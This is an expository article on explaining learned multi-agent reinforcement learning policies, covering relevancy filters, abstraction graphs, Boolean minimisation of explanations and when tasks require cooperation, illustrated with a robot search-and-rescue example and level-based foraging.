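# Using domain knowledge to filter explanations of learned policies

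## Learned policies, and why their explanations grow too long

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward that depends on what happens, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives an action (or the probabilities of several actions) for every situation the agent may meet. Researchers have trained policies for cars, warehouse robots and simulated rescue teams. People who work with such systems want to know what the policy does and under which conditions, and the field of explainable reinforcement learning develops ways to tell them.

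A full account of a policy is usually too long to use. One remedy is a relevancy filter, which uses domain knowledge to choose which agents, features of the situation and actions an explanation may mention. Domain knowledge here means facts about the task that people supply or that the rules of the environment fix in advance, such as the fact that a certain rescue takes two robots. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) introduced the filter for teams of agents while modifying an earlier algorithm. *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) had presented that algorithm as a way for a robot to answer questions from its human co-workers.

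### States, actions and rewards

The usual mathematical description of the learning problem is the Markov decision process. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as a tuple ⟨S, A, R, p⟩:

- S is the set of states. A state describes the situation at one moment through the values of a number of features, such as a robot's row and column on a map.
- A is the set of actions open to the agent.
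- R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s.
- p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state will be s′ when the agent takes action a in state s.

"Markov" refers to the assumption, built into p, that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π can be deterministic, where π(s) is a single action, or stochastic, where π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. For example, a stochastic policy might have a robot beside a fire fight it nine times in ten and wait otherwise. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of rewards over time.

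For a very small problem, one could print the policy as a table with a row for each state. In larger problems, a neural network usually computes the action, and a reader can't interpret its millions of numerical weights. Topin and Veloso (2019) observe in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* that a trained agent will produce a decision in any state, but no plan or set of rules.

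### Three robots and a joint policy

Boggess and colleagues use a search-and-rescue mission on a small grid as their running example. The team has three robots, one unmanned aerial vehicle (UAV) and two unmanned ground vehicles (UGV1 and UGV2). They have three tasks. Rescuing the victim takes the UAV and either ground vehicle. Removing the obstacle takes both ground vehicles. Any single robot can fight the fire, but a wall and the obstacle block the way to it. A robot can detect a task only from a neighbouring cell.

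With several agents, a joint state (x¹, …, xᴺ) lists the states of all N agents at one moment, and a joint action (a¹, …, aᴺ) lists their actions. A joint policy assigns to every joint state a probability distribution over joint actions. In *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes*, Boutilier described the multiagent Markov decision process as a general model for multiagent problems of this kind.

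Each added robot multiplies the number of joint actions and states. If each of three robots chooses among waiting, moving, rescuing, firefighting and clearing the obstacle, the team has 5³ = 125 joint actions. On a six-by-six grid, one robot can stand in 36 places and three robots in 36³ = 46,656 arrangements, ignoring walls and letting robots share a cell. Each of the three tasks may be finished or unfinished, which multiplies the total by eight, to 373,248 joint states. A table of this policy would need a row for each state, although a person can describe the mission in a short paragraph.

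A single joint policy assumes a controller that observes and directs the whole team. Real robots often have to act without one, each using only what it can observe locally. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025) extended the method to this case in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, where the order in which separate robots finish their tasks can be uncertain.

### From runs of the policy to a graph

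To describe a joint policy in words, the 2022 method starts with feature predicates, which are yes-or-no statements about one agent's state, such as "detects the victim". The rescue example has six, a "detects" and a "completes" for each of the three tasks. A "completes" predicate holds only at the step where a robot finishes the task and collects its reward, so two robots that finish a task together both satisfy it at that step.

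The answers to the six predicates, written as ones and zeros, form a robot's abstract state. Their order is victim detected, victim completed, fire detected, fire completed, obstacle detected, obstacle completed. A UAV next to the victim and nothing else has the code 100000. If UGV1 is beside the obstacle (000010) and UGV2 is on open ground (000000), the joint abstract state is the three codes joined into an 18-digit string. A UAV north of the victim and a UAV east of it get the same code, because no predicate encodes position.

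The trained policy then runs in the environment while the program records samples of the form (**x**, **a**, **x′**): a joint state, the joint action taken there and the joint state that followed. The program translates **x** and **x′** into their codes **s** and **s′** and draws an arrow from one to the other with the action as its label. Counting supplies the probabilities. In the usual form of the calculation,

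T(**s**, **a**, **s′**) = (number of times **a** led from **s** to **s′**) / (number of times **a** occurred in **s**).

If the joint action "UAV moves, both ground robots wait" occurred 40 times from one abstract state, and the UAV detected the victim in 10 of those cases, the arrow for that outcome gets probability 0.25. Some of this uncertainty arises because the predicates do not record how far the UAV was from the victim when it set off.

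The resulting graph is a policy abstraction. Boggess and colleagues call it sound because every arrow in it corresponds to at least one decision the policy made during sampling. This guarantee is fairly modest, since their evaluation runs lasted at most 10,000 steps and a behaviour that did not occur in them has no arrow. Users choose the predicates, and an explanation drawn from the graph cannot include a fact that no predicate expresses, such as a low battery. The users' knowledge of the task therefore shapes the explanation before any filter runs.

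Six predicates for each of three robots allow 2¹⁸ = 262,144 codes. (The general bound printed in the 2022 paper raises the number of predicates to the power of the number of agents, but the two should be multiplied.) Most of these codes can never occur. For instance, under the mission's rules, one ground robot cannot finish removing the obstacle without the other. A trained policy also directs the robots toward their tasks, so it visits few of the possible situations. In the example, it reached 63 states, with 577 transitions between them.

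This is a large reduction, but the graph is still unreadable. Each state has about nine outgoing arrows on average, and each arrow carries an action for three robots and connects two 18-digit codes. Boggess and colleagues consider an abstraction with hundreds of states and transitions too complex for people to understand. Larger teams generally produce larger graphs, and a version with four robots gave 732 states and 5,048 transitions. But the graph grows less regularly than the number of possible codes. Five robots gave 839 states and slightly fewer transitions, 4,985, while a simulated warehouse with 19 robots gave only 114 states. The graph's size depends on what the trained policy does as well as on the number of agents.

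### One decision or the whole policy

Saulières reports that explanations are commonly divided by scope. A local explanation accounts for the choice of one action, while a global explanation describes the policy as a whole. Many local methods come from research on classifiers and rank the input features by their influence on the output. For the rescue team, such a method might show that the victim's position strongly influenced the UAV's last move. Baier, Keane and colleagues, in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, point out that this kind of explanation leaves out how the action serves the agent's longer-term objective and how the agent will deal with the consequences. Topin and Veloso add that a human supervisor cannot use it to judge the system's overall competence or to decide whether to trust the system. Their single-agent method, a forerunner of the policy abstraction described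 above, also produces a graph of abstract states with transition probabilities computed from samples.

A global explanation has to compress the policy, and Boggess and colleagues do this by finding the most probable path through the graph from the start of the mission to its end. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its arrows. Giving each arrow the length −log T, where T is its probability, turns the product into a sum, so a standard route-finding algorithm can find the most probable path as the shortest one. In the example, this path has eight states. Keeping only the moments when a task is finished leaves a chart with three columns: the UAV and UGV2 rescue the victim, then UGV1 and UGV2 remove the obstacle, then the UAV fights the fire.

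The chart is easy to read, but it shows only the most probable path, which may not be very probable. If each of its seven arrows had a probability of 0.8, the whole path would have a probability of about 0.21. The chart also doesn't help the user with a robot that is standing still when it should be working. For that, users need to ask about particular behaviour, and the 2022 method accepts three types of question.

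| Question | In the rescue example | What the answer has to take into account |
|---|---|---|
| When do [agents] do [actions]? | When does the UAV rescue the victim? | All states where the action occurs, and all those where it does not |
| Why don't [agents] do [actions] in [states]? | Why don't UGV1 and UGV2 remove the obstacle in this state? | The state in the question, and all states where the action does occur |
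| What do [agents] do in [conditions]? | What does the UAV do when it detects the victim? | All states that meet the condition |

A "when" question can help a co-worker anticipate the robots' actions, and a "why not" question is useful for finding faults. The 2025 method keeps the three types, but its "what" question is about which tasks follow a given task.

These questions fall between the local and the global, because each is about a particular behaviour but its answer may depend on states from all over the graph. Even the "why not" question, which concerns a single moment, requires comparing that moment with every state in which the robots do remove the obstacle. A narrower question therefore does not necessarily have a short answer. Suppose the UAV takes part in a rescue in ten of the 63 states. A literal answer to "When does the UAV rescue the victim?" would list ten codes of 18 digits,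 or 180 yes-or-no statements, 120 of which would be about the fire and the obstacle.

### Truth, coverage and length

A shorter explanation can give up soundness or completeness, two terms that *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) borrowed from formal logic to study how a music recommender should explain its choices. Soundness is the extent to which each part of an explanation is true of the underlying system ("nothing but the truth"), and completeness is the extent to which the explanation describes all of that system ("the whole truth"). An explanation loses soundness when it replaces the real mechanism with a simpler one, and completeness when it describes only part of the mechanism. For policies, the explanation describes the agents' behaviour, or whatever part of it the user has asked about.

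Completeness and correctness can be hard to separate when the answer states a condition. "The UAV rescues the victim when it detects the victim" leaves out the ground robot. This omission makes the sentence false as well as incomplete, because the sentence now also covers the case in which the UAV has reached the victim alone and can only wait. Leaving out the fire does not make the sentence false, provided that the fire doesn't affect what the policy does.

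A long explanation can overload users by containing more information than they can or will use. Boggess and colleagues argue for brevity because redundant information may overwhelm or confuse people and lower their satisfaction and trust. This is an empirical claim, and it does not always hold. Kulesza and colleagues expected their fullest explanations to overload people, but in a study with 17 participants those explanations produced three of the four best scores for understanding. However, their material was a set of paper sheets about a short playlist, which takes far less reading than a graph with 577 transitions.

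An answer of usable length has to omit most of the graph. Users can choose some of what to leave out, since people in a large environment are often interested in only some of the agents or tasks, such as the robots nearby, as Boggess and colleagues note in the 2025 paper. The software that composes the answer has to choose the rest. Hayes and Shah used Boolean minimisation, which searches for the shortest rule that separates the states in question from the others, but even a very short rule can mention the fire. The relevancy filter removes the fire from the available vocabulary beforehand, based on someone's knowledge that a rescue does not depend on it.

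## Explaining a policy by the shortest rule that separates states

A co-worker who asks a robot when it stops wants a condition, such as "when a person is near". Hayes and Shah find this condition by searching for the shortest rule that separates the states in which the robot took the action from those in which it did not. They designed the method for a single robot, and it has no relevancy filter. But people still decide beforehand what a description may mention, which partly serves a filter's purpose.

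### From a question to a sentence

Programmers first annotate the robot's control code to mark the variables to track and the functions that count as actions. The system records both while the robot works. The programmers also write the predicates, each with a phrase such as "the part is within reach". The method needs only recorded states and actions, so it works the same way whether a neural network or a set of if-statements chose the actions.

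A user's question has to fit one of three templates, which Boggess and colleagues later adapted for teams. For "When do you stop?", the computation goes as follows:

1. Match the question to a template, and the word "stop" to a marked function.
2. Sort the recorded states into target states, where the robot stopped, and non-target states, where it did something else.
3. Evaluate every predicate in every state, which turns each state into a vector of ones and zeros.
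4. Find a short Boolean formula that is true of all the target vectors and false of all the non-target vectors.
5. Replace the predicates in the formula with their phrases and put the result into a sentence that begins "I stop when".

A "why didn't you" question also needs a separating formula, but the formula separates the single state in question from the states where the robot does take the action. The answer names the predicates that differ. For a "what do you do when" question, the system starts from a condition instead, finds the states that meet it, and reports the actions the robot takes there.

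The formula in step 4 is a list of clauses joined by "or", where each clause consists of predicates or their negations joined by "and". This form translates easily into English, although the sentences can be stiff. A fixed sentence frame also cannot add anything missing from the formula.

A large language model can write more natural sentences, but it may add a plausible condition from general knowledge of the task that the policy does not use. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-4 on agents in a simulated search-and-rescue environment. Given an observation and the task description, GPT-4 tended to explain the agent's actions as attempts to rescue victims. In ambiguous states where the agent was actually following a search policy, 90% of the explanations were accurate when GPT-4 also received a decision path, a chain of conditions extracted from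 the agent's behaviour. None were accurate under the two comparison methods, which lacked this path.

### Minimising a formula by hand

Step 4 is an old problem in electrical engineering. McCluskey's *Minimization of Boolean Functions* (1956) extended a method by the logician W. V. Quine to simplify the switching circuits in computers and telephone exchanges, where a shorter formula could save equipment. Hayes and Shah use the resulting Quine–McCluskey algorithm to shorten explanations.

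Three predicates describe the state of an invented delivery robot, in this order: a person is near, the robot is at the bench, and the bench lamp is on. The robot stops whenever a person is near or it is at the bench, and the lamp has no effect. If the recorded runs include all eight combinations of the predicates, the robot stops in six (010, 011, 100, 101, 110 and 111) and keeps moving in two (000 and 001).

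The algorithm repeatedly applies one merging rule. If two target codes differ in exactly one digit, it replaces that digit with a dash, because either value gives a target code. For example, 010 and 011 merge into `01-`, which means "nobody near, at the bench, lamp on or off". Patterns that already contain dashes can also merge if their dashes are in the same places. McCluskey points out that grouping the codes by their number of ones saves work, because only codes in neighbouring groups can differ in a single digit.

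| Number of ones | Target codes | Patterns after one merge | Patterns after two merges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 010, 100 | `01-`, `-10`, `10-`, `1-0` | `-1-`, `1--` |
| 2 | 011, 101, 110 | `-11`, `1-1`, `11-` | |
| 3 | 111 | | |

Every code and every one-dash pattern has merged into a larger pattern, so only `-1-` and `1--` are left. These two can't merge because their dashes are in different places. Patterns that can't merge further are the formula's prime implicants, the candidates for its clauses.

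The algorithm then chooses the fewest prime implicants that cover all the target codes. Code 010 fits only `-1-`, and code 100 fits only `1--`, so the formula needs both. Together they cover all six target codes and neither non-target code. The robot's answer is "I stop when a person is near or I am at the bench".

The minimiser removed the lamp from the rule without any information about what lamps do. It could do this because the runs included each situation, such as the robot being at the bench, both with the lamp on and with it off. With data this complete, the minimiser can find an irrelevant feature by itself.

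The shortest formula is not always unique, even with complete data. McCluskey gives a function of three variables that is true for every combination except 000 and 111. It has two shortest formulas, each with three clauses of two variables. Both formulas agree on all eight combinations, so choosing between them changes only the wording.

### Combinations that never occurred

Now suppose a motion sensor switches the lamp on whenever the robot is at the bench, and the lamp is off at all other times. The runs then contain only four of the eight codes. The robot kept moving in 000 and stopped in 011, 100 and 111. The remaining four codes (001, 010, 101 and 110) are neither target nor non-target, because no recorded state produced them.

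Circuit designers have a standard treatment for such gaps, which they call "don't-care" entries. They give each one whichever value, 0 or 1, makes the circuit simpler. In the algorithm, don't-care codes take part in the merging, but the final formula does not have to cover them. For the delivery robot, every code except 000 is now available for merging, and the prime implicants are `1--`, `-1-` and `--1`. Code 100 still requires `1--`. Code 011, however, fits both `-1-` and `--1`, which leaves two formulas of equal length:

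- "I stop when a person is near or I am at the bench."
- "I stop when a person is near or the lamp is on."

Both patterns hold in every recorded state, so the runs give no reason to prefer one over the other. The choice may depend on a detail such as the order in which the program examines them, and the explanation could use an accidental feature instead of the real one.

The University of Arizona's lecture slides *Logic Optimization 2* work through a similar case. Of the eight combinations of the variables a, b and c, two must give 1, three must give 0 and three are don't-cares. The algorithm ends with a choice between "b and not c, or a and not b" and "b and not c, or a and not c". The two formulas give different outputs when a and c are true and b is false, which is one of the don't-cares.

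This disagreement is harmless in a circuit if the combination can never occur, which is one of the reasons McCluskey gives for leaving an output unspecified. With a robot, a combination may be missing from the recorded runs because it is impossible or because it has not come up yet. For example, if a worker switches on the lamp while the robot is elsewhere, the code is 001 and the lamp rule wrongly predicts that the robot will stop. Someone who knows the task can often tell which missing combinations are impossible, which can't be determined from the recorded runs alone.

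The opposite approach, treating every unobserved combination as non-target, is no better here. Codes 011 and 111 merge into `-11`, but 100 cannot merge with another code, so the answer becomes "I stop when I am at the bench and the lamp is on, or when a person is near, I am not at the bench and the lamp is off". This is longer than either of the other rules and mentions the lamp twice. The multi-robot version by Boggess and colleagues also passes the minimiser only a list of ones and a list of zeros, so its treatment of the remaining codes depends on the minimiser.

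A description overstates when it covers any of the states in which the robot does not take the action, and its false positive rate is the share of those states that it covers. It understates when it misses any of the states in which the robot does take the action, and its false negative rate is the share of those states that it misses. The table compares the three rules with the robot's actual behaviour in all eight combinations.

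| The robot stops when ... | False positives (overstatement) | False negatives (understatement) |
|---|---|---|
| a person is near, or it is at the bench | 0 of 2 | 0 of 6 |
| a person is near, or the lamp is on | 1 of 2 | 1 of 6 |
| it is at the bench with the lamp on, or a person is near while it is away from the bench with the lamp off | 0 of 2 | 3 of 6 |

All three rules have error rates of zero on the four recorded codes, so they would all pass a check against the recorded data. The table also counts every combination once, whereas a user would care more about the common ones. If people rarely touch the lamp, the lamp rule will seldom mislead anyone, but it will do so in unusual situations, when people are most likely to ask for an explanation.

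### Programmers' choices as a filter

The programmers could have prevented the tie by not writing a lamp predicate. The recorded codes would then be 00, 01, 10 and 11, with a stop in all but the first, and the correct rule would be the only shortest one. This is filtering by domain knowledge, and it works because the programmers know that the lamp doesn't influence the robot, which they could not have learned from the runs with the motion sensor.

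Leaving out predicates can make the explanation wrong or impossible. If the programmers keep the lamp predicate but leave out the bench predicate, the lamp rule is the only shortest rule, and it is wrong. If they leave out both, a robot stopped at the bench and a robot moving through an empty aisle get the same code, 0. That code then belongs to both the target and non-target sets, and no formula can be both true and false of it. The algorithm requires that the two sets do not overlap, so the predicates have to distinguish every situation in which the robot stops from every one in which it doesn't.

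Topin and Veloso point out this dependence on people, describing the explanations as based on "important program state variables" and "important functions" that an operator specifies. They also say the method needs a model of the environment, which may be more complicated than the policy it helps to explain. Both criticisms are fair, but a trained network has no built-in concept of a bench, so a person has to supply the word.

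The programmers choose the vocabulary once, for all future questions. A delivery robot might need the lamp to read a label with its camera but ignore the lamp when deciding whether to stop. The lamp then has to be in the vocabulary, so answers about stopping can mention it too. A relevancy filter instead selects from the vocabulary again for each question.

### Delivery, balancing and a part out of reach

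Hayes and Shah present case studies of a robot that delivers parts, a controller that balances a pole, and a robot that inspects parts. To cover different kinds of controller, they report results for hand-written conditional logic, tabular reinforcement learning (which stores its learned values in a table), and deep reinforcement learning (which uses a neural network).

In a delivery task, many of the useful predicates are already yes-or-no facts, such as whether the robot is holding a part. Pole balancing, a standard control problem in which a cart moves left or right to keep a hinged pole upright, has continuous states instead. They include quantities such as the angle of the pole and the speed of the cart, and exactly the same values may never occur twice. A list of these states would be useless to a person, so someone has to decide where to divide the numbers, for instance by defining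 a predicate for "the pole is leaning right". This decision affects whether any rule can separate the states. A pole that leans right but is swinging quickly back to the left may call for a different push from one that is still falling, and without a predicate for the direction of the swing, a rule would treat the two cases the same.

The inspection study includes a fault in which the robot does not inspect a part when it should. When a person asks why, the robot answers that it cannot reach the part. The system produces this answer by comparing the robot's present state with the states in which it does inspect parts, and finding that they differ in the predicate about reach. The person can then look at where the part is lying without having to read any code. Hayes and Shah note that even co-workers who can inspect the code may gain no useful insight into the robot's behaviour, particularly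 when statistical methods encode the policy.

The diagnosis illustrates the method's purpose well, but one fault is weak evidence that non-experts could diagnose faults in general. The diagnosis also depended on someone having written a predicate about reach. Without that predicate, the faulty state could have the same code as states in which the robot inspects normally, and the method would then have no difference to report.

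Accidental features are a particular danger in "why didn't you" questions. The formula only has to separate one state from the others, so any predicate that had one value during every earlier inspection and has the other value now is enough. Suppose the part is out of reach and a warehouse door happens to be open that was closed during every earlier inspection. "Because the door is open" is then as short as "because the part is out of reach" and separates the recorded states equally well. A user who knows the door is irrelevant would reject this answer, but a newcomer might believe it and close the door.

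### When there is no short answer

A larger vocabulary makes the sets less likely to overlap, but minimisation then takes much more computation. Each position in a pattern can hold a 1, a 0 or a dash, so n predicates allow 3ⁿ patterns. Three predicates allow 27, ten allow 59,049, and the 18 digits that describe the rescue team of three robots allow about 387 million. Only some of these patterns occur in a given problem, but the worst-case computation still grows exponentially. Choosing the fewest prime implicants can also be slow. When every remaining target code fits at least two of them and none is clearly better, the exact procedure may have to try many combinations. McCluskey called this enumeration "not completely satisfactory" and also described a faster procedure that gives a good approximation but does not guarantee the shortest formula.

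Even after a successful minimisation, the formula for a complicated policy may be too long to use. In an extreme case, a robot might turn only when an odd number of its predicates are true. With three predicates, the target codes are 001, 010, 100 and 111. No two of them differ in just one digit, so none can be merged, and the shortest formula has four clauses that each mention all three predicates. With ten predicates, a rule of this kind needs 512 clauses. The review *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (2022) makes a related complaint that in larger problems the list of predicates becomes too long and the explanation stops making sense.

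Hayes and Shah's system refuses to answer when the formula contains too many clauses. This spares the user a sentence too long to follow, but the refusals will mainly affect complicated behaviour, which people most need explained.

Another option is to accept a slightly wrong rule. Removing a whole clause can only make the rule cover too few states. If the delivery robot's answer is cut to "I stop when a person is near", it misses two of the six combinations in which the robot stops, but it includes none in which the robot moves. Removing one condition from inside a clause has the opposite effect, because the clause then covers more states. The rescue rule that omits the ground robot is too broad for this reason. How much error to accept depends on how the answer will be used. Someone deciding whether it is safe to walk in front of the robot would be much worse off with a rule that includes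 states in which the robot moves than with one that leaves out some of its stops.

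## What it means for a task to require cooperation

A relevancy filter for a team relies on facts such as "rescuing the victim takes the UAV and a ground vehicle", which Boggess and colleagues take as given. In multi-agent planning, a program works out in advance what each agent should do. *A Formal Analysis of Required Cooperation in Multi-agent Planning* (Zhang and Kambhampati, 2014) precisely defines when a planning problem needs more than one agent. The definition is meant partly for human-robot teams. When a robot cannot do a task, its human partner needs to know whether the task is impossible or the robot needs help.

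### Problems that no single agent can solve

A planning problem consists of state variables (such as the location of a package), a set of agents with their own actions, an initial state and a goal. Each action has preconditions and changes some of the variables. A plan is a sequence of actions, each assigned to an agent, that leads from the initial state to the goal.

A problem is k-agent solvable if some group of k agents can reach the goal without the others. It requires cooperation if it is solvable but not 1-agent solvable, so every plan that solves it includes actions by at least two agents. An unsolvable problem does not require cooperation, because more agents would not help.

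To test whether a task requires cooperation, one can look for a plan for each agent with all the others removed. This is quick for the rescue mission, where each search covers at most 36 × 8 = 288 states. No robot can finish the mission alone, since none can rescue the victim alone.

For larger problems the search can become unmanageable. Zhang and Kambhampati prove that deciding whether a solvable problem requires cooperation is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, however long the computation takes. The complete problems are the hardest in the class. An efficient method for any one of them could be used to solve every problem in PSPACE efficiently, but nobody knows such a method.

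Deciding whether a task requires cooperation is in PSPACE because the test above consists of one single-agent planning problem per agent, and each of these is in PSPACE. To show that it is also among the hardest problems in PSPACE, Zhang and Kambhampati start from any single-agent planning problem and add a helper with only one action. This action reaches the goal immediately, but only the original agent can satisfy its precondition, using an action available from the start. So the two agents together can always solve the new problem, which requires cooperation exactly when the original agent could not reach the goal alone. A test for required cooperation would therefore also determine whether the original problem has a solution, a question already known to be PSPACE-complete.

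### Why one agent may not be enough

Since a direct test is impractical in general, Zhang and Kambhampati look for conditions that can make cooperation necessary. Agents can differ in three ways:

- **The values of their variables.** If each truck can only be at locations in its own city, moving packages within two cities takes at least two trucks.
- **Their variables.** One rover may have a variable for its camera and another a variable for its rock-analysis equipment. A mission that needs both instruments then takes both rovers.
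- **Their capabilities**, meaning the actions they can perform. A truck cannot fly, so delivering a package from one city to an address away from the airport in another takes at least a truck and a plane.

Differences in what agents can do make cooperation necessary only if the problem requires those different capabilities. For example, a truck can make a delivery within one city without a plane.

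Agents can also differ in ways that have nothing to do with why a problem requires cooperation. Suppose two trucks start at location *a*, one running on gas and the other on diesel. One package has to go to *b* and another to *c*, and the only roads are one-way from *a* to each destination. A truck that drives to *b* can't come back for the other delivery, so the problem takes two trucks, and it would still take two if both ran on diesel.

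Zhang and Kambhampati's "super agent", an imaginary agent that combines all the values, variables and capabilities of the others, helps to separate these cases. A vehicle that can both drive and fly could deliver the package to the other city alone, which suggests that the task requires cooperation because the truck and plane differ. A truck that runs on either fuel would still be stuck at *b*, so the difference in fuel can't be the only reason that task requires cooperation.

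The idea also speeds up planning. A later version of the paper, by Zhang, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2016), describes a planner that solves a problem for one combined agent and then divides the plan among the real agents. In one air-travel problem with six agents, it had to consider 9,152 actions instead of 54,912. On larger problems, it solved 98.1% within the time limit, while a leading competitor solved 78.8%.

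Identical agents may need each other for two reasons. One is that a single agent cannot reach all the states it needs to, as with the one-way roads or a robot whose battery is too small for the whole job.

The other reason is a circular dependency, which Zhang and Kambhampati illustrate with a burglary. Two identical burglars are in a room with a diamond and want to move it to the next room. Taking the diamond locks the door, and the switch that unlocks it is in the next room. A lone burglar who takes the diamond can't get out to press the switch. With two burglars, one walks to the next room before the other takes the diamond, then presses the switch so that the other can carry the diamond out. The dependency is circular because a locked door limits where a burglar can go, and unlocking it depends on where a burglar is.

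Zhang and Kambhampati prove that if neither of these two reasons applies to a problem with identical agents, and the goal concerns the world and not the agents' own final states, any one of the agents can solve it alone. The theorem can't be used to show that a problem requires cooperation, because one agent may be able to solve it even when one of the reasons applies. For example, a robot with a limited battery needs no help if the job is short.

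### Required by the problem, required by one task, or only practised

The burglars never have to act at the same moment. Zhang and Kambhampati deliberately allow only one action at a time, since simultaneous actions can only add reasons for cooperation. By contrast, the UAV and a ground vehicle have to rescue the victim in the same joint action. Agents following a learned policy may also cooperate when nothing requires it. For each of these three kinds of cooperation, the table gives a case where it occurs without the other two.

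| Case | The whole problem requires cooperation | A task requires two agents in one joint action | The policy cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A truck and a plane have to relay a package, but a badly trained plane leaves before the truck arrives | Yes | No | No |
| Two agents carry blocks to another room by hand and leave a two-person table unused | No | Yes, for moving the table | No |
| Two cooks pass onions across a counter, though either could make the soup alone | No | No | Yes |

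The first case involves a failure, and it has to. If a problem requires cooperation, any policy that reaches the goal must include some.

The table comes from a planning problem in which agents move blocks between rooms. *Solving Multiagent Planning Problems with Concurrent Conditional Effects* (Furelos-Blanco and Jonsson, 2019) uses this problem to illustrate actions that depend on what other agents do at the same time. The agents can load the blocks onto the table, carry it together and tip it to unload, but an agent can also carry blocks in its arms, so the joint task is optional. A whole problem also requires cooperation when every route to the goal includes a joint task, as in the rescue mission.

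The cooks are from the video game Overcooked. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod et al., 2025) measures how much trained agents cooperate in the game by counting "constructive interdependencies". These are pairs of actions in which one player's action creates a condition for the other's later action. For example, one player puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up. This counts only if the onion ends up in a soup and isn't just passed back and forth. In a kitchen where cooperation was optional, the researchers paired each agent with a copy of itself. Two pairs, trained by different methods, both scored 120 points, but one averaged 10.23 constructive interdependencies and the other 1.82.

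In a second kitchen, a counter separated the players and neither could make soup alone. When people played with the trained agents there, the correlation between score and constructive interdependencies was 0.81, compared with 0.19 in the open kitchen. A high score is therefore weak evidence of cooperation unless the task requires it. Measuring constructive interdependencies misses some cooperation, such as two cooks keeping out of each other's way.

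Efficiency is a common reason for optional cooperation. The survey *Cooperative Multi-Agent Planning* (Torreño, Onaindia and colleagues, 2017) describes a package that one haulage company could deliver to a factory alone, although the best plan is to transfer it to a second company halfway. Reinforcement learning rewards good performance, so a policy may well learn to make the transfer. Someone who only watched the runs could easily conclude, wrongly, that the delivery requires both companies.

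Torreño and colleagues call a single goal a group goal if every plan for it involves at least two agents. Checking goals one at a time can miss a need for cooperation. In the example with the one-way roads, delivering either package alone takes one truck, but delivering both takes two, and a list of requirements for each task would omit the need for two trucks.

### Minimal cooperating sets

The requirement that Boggess and colleagues use concerns one task and one joint action. A convenient way to write it down is to list the minimal cooperating sets, the groups of agents that can complete the task together but would fail if any member left. Game theorists have an equivalent notion, the minimal winning coalition, which *Complexity of coalition structure generation* (2011) defines as a winning group that loses if any player defects. For the rescue mission the sets are:

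- victim: {UAV, UGV1} and {UAV, UGV2}
- obstacle: {UGV1, UGV2}
- fire: {UAV}, {UGV1} and {UGV2}

A task requires cooperation if some group can complete it and none of the task's minimal sets has only one member. The filter uses these minimal sets to decide which combinations of actions count as a rescue.

In the rescue mission, the sets come from an engineer's statement. Planning researchers have shorter ways to write such statements. Furelos-Blanco and Jonsson describe one that gives each object a range, so that [2,10] means that at least two and at most ten agents must handle it together. A range only counts agents, so one starting at two would let both ground vehicles rescue the victim without the UAV. Minimal sets, however, cannot express an upper limit, because they assume that extra agents do no harm.

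### Working out the sets from the rules of a game

The requirement to cooperate can instead come from the environment's rules. Level-based foraging, one of the three environments in which Boggess and colleagues tested their method, is a simple example. Agents move around a grid scattered with food, and every agent and piece of food has a level. As Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020) explain in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, agents next to a piece of food can collect it if they try at the same time and their levels add up to at least the food's level.

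Suppose agents A1, A2 and A3 have levels 1, 2 and 3, and a piece of food has level 3. A1 and A2 each fail alone but succeed together, because 1 + 2 = 3. A3 succeeds alone. Any larger group that contains A3 also succeeds, but its other members aren't needed. The minimal sets are therefore {A3} and {A1, A2}.

This food does not require cooperation, because A3 can collect it alone. But A1 can never collect it without help. An explanation of A1's behaviour needs to mention a partner, whereas an explanation of A3's behaviour may not. The same calculation for other food levels gives:

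| Food level | Minimal cooperating sets | Requires cooperation? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {A1}, {A2}, {A3} | No |
| 2 | {A2}, {A3} | No |
| 3 | {A3}, {A1, A2} | No |
| 4 | {A1, A3}, {A2, A3} | Yes |
| 5 | {A2, A3} | Yes |
| 6 | {A1, A2, A3} | Yes |

The list can become much longer than the rule. With nine level-1 agents and level-4 food, any four agents form a minimal set, so the list contains 126 sets.

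Some versions of the game force agents to cooperate. In one variant in *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the food's level equals the sum of all the agents' levels, so every agent has to take part. *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the sum of the three lowest levels and states that this prevents any agent from collecting food alone, but whether it does depends on the agents' levels. If three agents have level 1 and a fourth has level 3, the food has level 3, and the fourth agent can collect it alone. Where the rules are available, it is worth calculating which sets of agents can collect the food, even if an engineer has already described them.

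### What rewards can reveal

Rewards offer a third source of evidence. Boggess and colleagues assume that agents who finish a task together each receive part of the reward at that step. Rewards that arrive together would then identify the participants. In level-based foraging, Papoudakis and colleagues give the reward of agent i as

rᵢ = (food level × level of agent i) / (sum of all food levels × sum of the levels of the agents loading).

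If the level-3 food is the only food on the grid, A1 and A2 receive rewards of 1/3 and 2/3 for collecting it together. If all three agents load it, A1, A2 and A3 receive 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 at the same step, although A3 could have collected it alone for the full reward of 1. The agents that receive a reward are those that took part, which can be a larger group than the task needs.

If the whole team shares every reward, the rewards no longer show which agents took part in a task. The game's software, *lb foraging*, has a setting that gives all agents the same reward. With this setting on, an agent on the far side of the grid would appear to have helped. Conversely, if only the truck that makes the final delivery in a relay receives a reward, the plane that brought the package earlier seems to have played no part.

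Finding the minimal sets from rewards would also require seeing smaller groups try and fail. A well-trained policy rarely produces such failures, because training discourages attempts that receive no reward.

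## How a filter picks the relevant agents, features and actions

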